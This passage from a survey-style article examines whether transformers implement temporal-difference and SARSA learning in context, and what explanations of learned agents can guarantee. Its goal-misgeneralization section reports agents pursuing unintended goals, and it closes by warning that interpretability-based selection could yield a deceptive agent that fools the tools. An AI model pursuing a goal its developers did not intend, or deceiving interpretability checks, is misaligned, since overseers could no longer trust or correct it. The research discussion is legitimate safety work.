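Claims that a transformer "implements" a reinforcement learning algorithm can mean that some set of weights would run the algorithm, that training finds such weights, or that the trained network still runs the algorithm on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence is strongest for the first of these.

The best-studied case is temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way to estimate a state's value, which is the expected return from that state under a fixed policy. After each step, TD moves the estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the estimates for both states are 5, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 5.5 and the first state's estimate rises by some fraction of 0.5.

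Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down weights that make a transformer do this exactly. Suppose the context contains $n$ steps, with features $\phi_j$ describing the $j$-th state. The estimated value of that state is $w^\top\phi_j$, and layer $l$ of the network carries out the update

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1}+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_{j+1}-w_l^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

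where $R_{j+1}$ is the reward and $\alpha$ the step size. The proof uses linear attention, a simplified form of the operation by which transformers combine parts of their input.

With these weights, the equation holds for every context, including contexts from tasks outside the support. But this guarantees only that the network runs TD, not that its value estimate is accurate. For example, a single state that always leads back to itself with a reward of 1 has a true value of 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. If $\alpha=1$ and the state has one feature equal to 1, a three-layer network outputs 2.71 and a 15-layer network outputs 7.94, because each layer performs only one update.

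Wang and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. They trained it only to estimate values accurately, and it could have represented other algorithms. On average over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the TD construction. TD emerged only when the tasks varied enough, and did not emerge if the features or the transition probabilities stayed the same in every task.

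Proofs that training finds such weights are still limited. For a simplified one-layer version, Wang and colleagues prove that once the weights enter a certain set, training keeps them there. They do not prove that training reaches this set, and only some of its members are known to implement TD. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for a restricted transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, the TD weights minimise a training loss as the number of layers goes to infinity. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends this kind of result to softmax attention, the standard form, when both the context and the number of layers grow without limit. However, training may not reach such a minimum, and other minima may give networks that behave differently on unfamiliar tasks.

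*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* proves that training converges if it starts close enough to the right weights. The paper covers SARSA and actor-critic, a method that improves a policy and its value estimates together. For both, the network learns to copy updates calculated by a conventional program, so the researchers choose the algorithm in advance. The theorem applies to one layer of linear attention. In the experiments, a single-head softmax version did not match the program.

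If training reached the constructed weights exactly, the network would run the same algorithm on any task, because its weights are frozen. In practice, training only comes close, and it may leave some weights unchanged. For example, if one of four features is zero in every training task, the weights that multiply it receive no training signal and keep their initial values. The network may then make errors on a new task where that feature matters. The convergence theorem excludes this case by requiring training data that vary in every relevant direction. In the cliff experiment described earlier, the trained network's results matched those of the SARSA program to two decimal places.

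Larger networks may learn a method that no textbook describes. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in small grids and branching mazes, given a record of earlier exploration. They measured what information they could read from its activations, and blocked its access to particular memories to see which ones it needed. They found no sign that it relied on value estimates, as temporal-difference (TD) learning does, or that it planned a route step by step.

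In the grids, the network appears to work out the positions of the current cell and the goal, calculate the direction from one to the other, and move that way. It took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. In a maze with 127 states, only six require a left or right turn into a new branch. The network appears to mark memories that lie on the route through these six states, follow the route when it is on it, and otherwise move back towards the entrance.

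These strategies suit the training tasks, where heading straight for the goal worked because all the grids had the same connections between cells. It would probably fail in a grid with a wall across the direct route. Knowing how a network navigates is therefore much more useful than knowing only that it has learned a general skill such as "navigation".

### A capable agent with the wrong aim

An agent can also keep its skills on a new task but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order in a simulated 3D world with obstacles. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner sometimes visits the spheres in the right order and then disappears at random. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the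 order after the partner had gone.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed this partner and kept losing reward, although it receives its past rewards as an input and could in principle have used them to detect the mistake. It scored far worse than a random policy. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck. They call the first failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits a different goal that worked equally well in training. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

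The belief account would not have predicted what this agent would do. Every partner in training was reliable, so no training task explains both the partner's route and the penalties. Bayes' rule then leaves the belief undefined, as it does for a goal outside the training arc, and the agent could either keep following the partner or start exploring.

Looking for the partner's position in the agent's memory would also not have shown which goal the agent had learned. Training explicitly required the network to predict that position, and an agent with the intended goal would also need it to learn from the expert. To tell the two goals apart, researchers would have to find out what the network does when the partner's route conflicts with the rewards.

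Greater capability can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of its environment and of reward. If the reward model is systematically wrong, a better environment model helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

It is unclear how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce failures, although the sphere-visiting agent came from a separate project to train agents that learn from others.

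### From explanation to guarantee

An explanation of a trained agent's behaviour amounts to a guarantee if it describes everything in the computation that affects the agent's actions, holds for every history the agent could encounter on the tasks in question, and comes with a proof that the described algorithm performs well or stays safe on those tasks.

An approximate description can be enough if its error has a proven limit. Suppose that after every history, the description gives action probabilities within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the agent's true ones. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the agent departs from the described behaviour is then at most $T\epsilon$. To keep this bound at 1% or less over 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ must be no more than 0.00001.

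Checking a sample of histories can show that the description usually fits histories of that kind, but it cannot establish such a limit for all histories. A developer who can sample those histories can also test the agent's performance directly. The advantage of an explanation would be that it also covers histories nobody has sampled, which requires a proof about the weights.

The TD construction of Wang and colleagues comes closest to a complete description and holds for every context, but it estimates values and does not choose actions. The SARSA network comes closer to control, since it produces updated parameters that a separate program uses to select actions. Its two weight matrices contain 24,200 numbers, while AdA has 353 million parameters, nearly 15,000 times as many.

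Even a complete proof that a network runs SARSA would not make the network safe. SARSA learns from the rewards it receives, so without prior information about a cliff, it may have to fall off before it learns to stay away. A safety guarantee would require proof that the network runs an algorithm with its own safety theorem, and that theorem would still have conditions, such as having a policy that is safe on every possible task. An engineer who wants the safety guarantee of Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm can program that algorithm directly.

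### Using partial explanations to find faults

An explanation of what an agent has learned can help researchers find its failures, even if it isn't a proof. If a fault affects one task in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random tasks has only about a 10% chance of finding it. A researcher who suspects the cause can construct such a task and find the fault on the first attempt. For example, Fang and Rajan's account of the grid agent suggests testing it with a wall between the start and the goal.

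The belief account is useful in the same way, although Alver and Precup's evidence for it comes from two toy problems. They use it to explain several failures reported by others. RL² does poorly when rewards are sparse, which makes sense if it needs rewards to identify its task. A simulated ant trained to run forwards could not run backwards, and nothing in its training had indicated that running backwards was a possible task. These explanations came after the failures, so they are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be, but they suggest what to test on the next agent.

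Chen and colleagues' tests need only an agent's predictions, not its weights. A developer who relies on a theorem about Bayesian agents could run them before deployment. Failing would show that the theorem does not apply as stated, but passing would not prove that it does, because the two conditions they check are necessary but not sufficient.

Researchers have also fixed some faults by changing the training. Shah and colleagues studied agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. Training with the coin placed at random in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to collect it anywhere. In another game, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, and training on 100-step episodes fixed this. The sphere-visiting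 agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners.

These repairs add the missing situations to training, so developers first have to identify those situations. Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, could help developers select agents that produce good outputs for good reasons. They also warn that this selection could produce a deceptive agent that also fools the interpretability tools.
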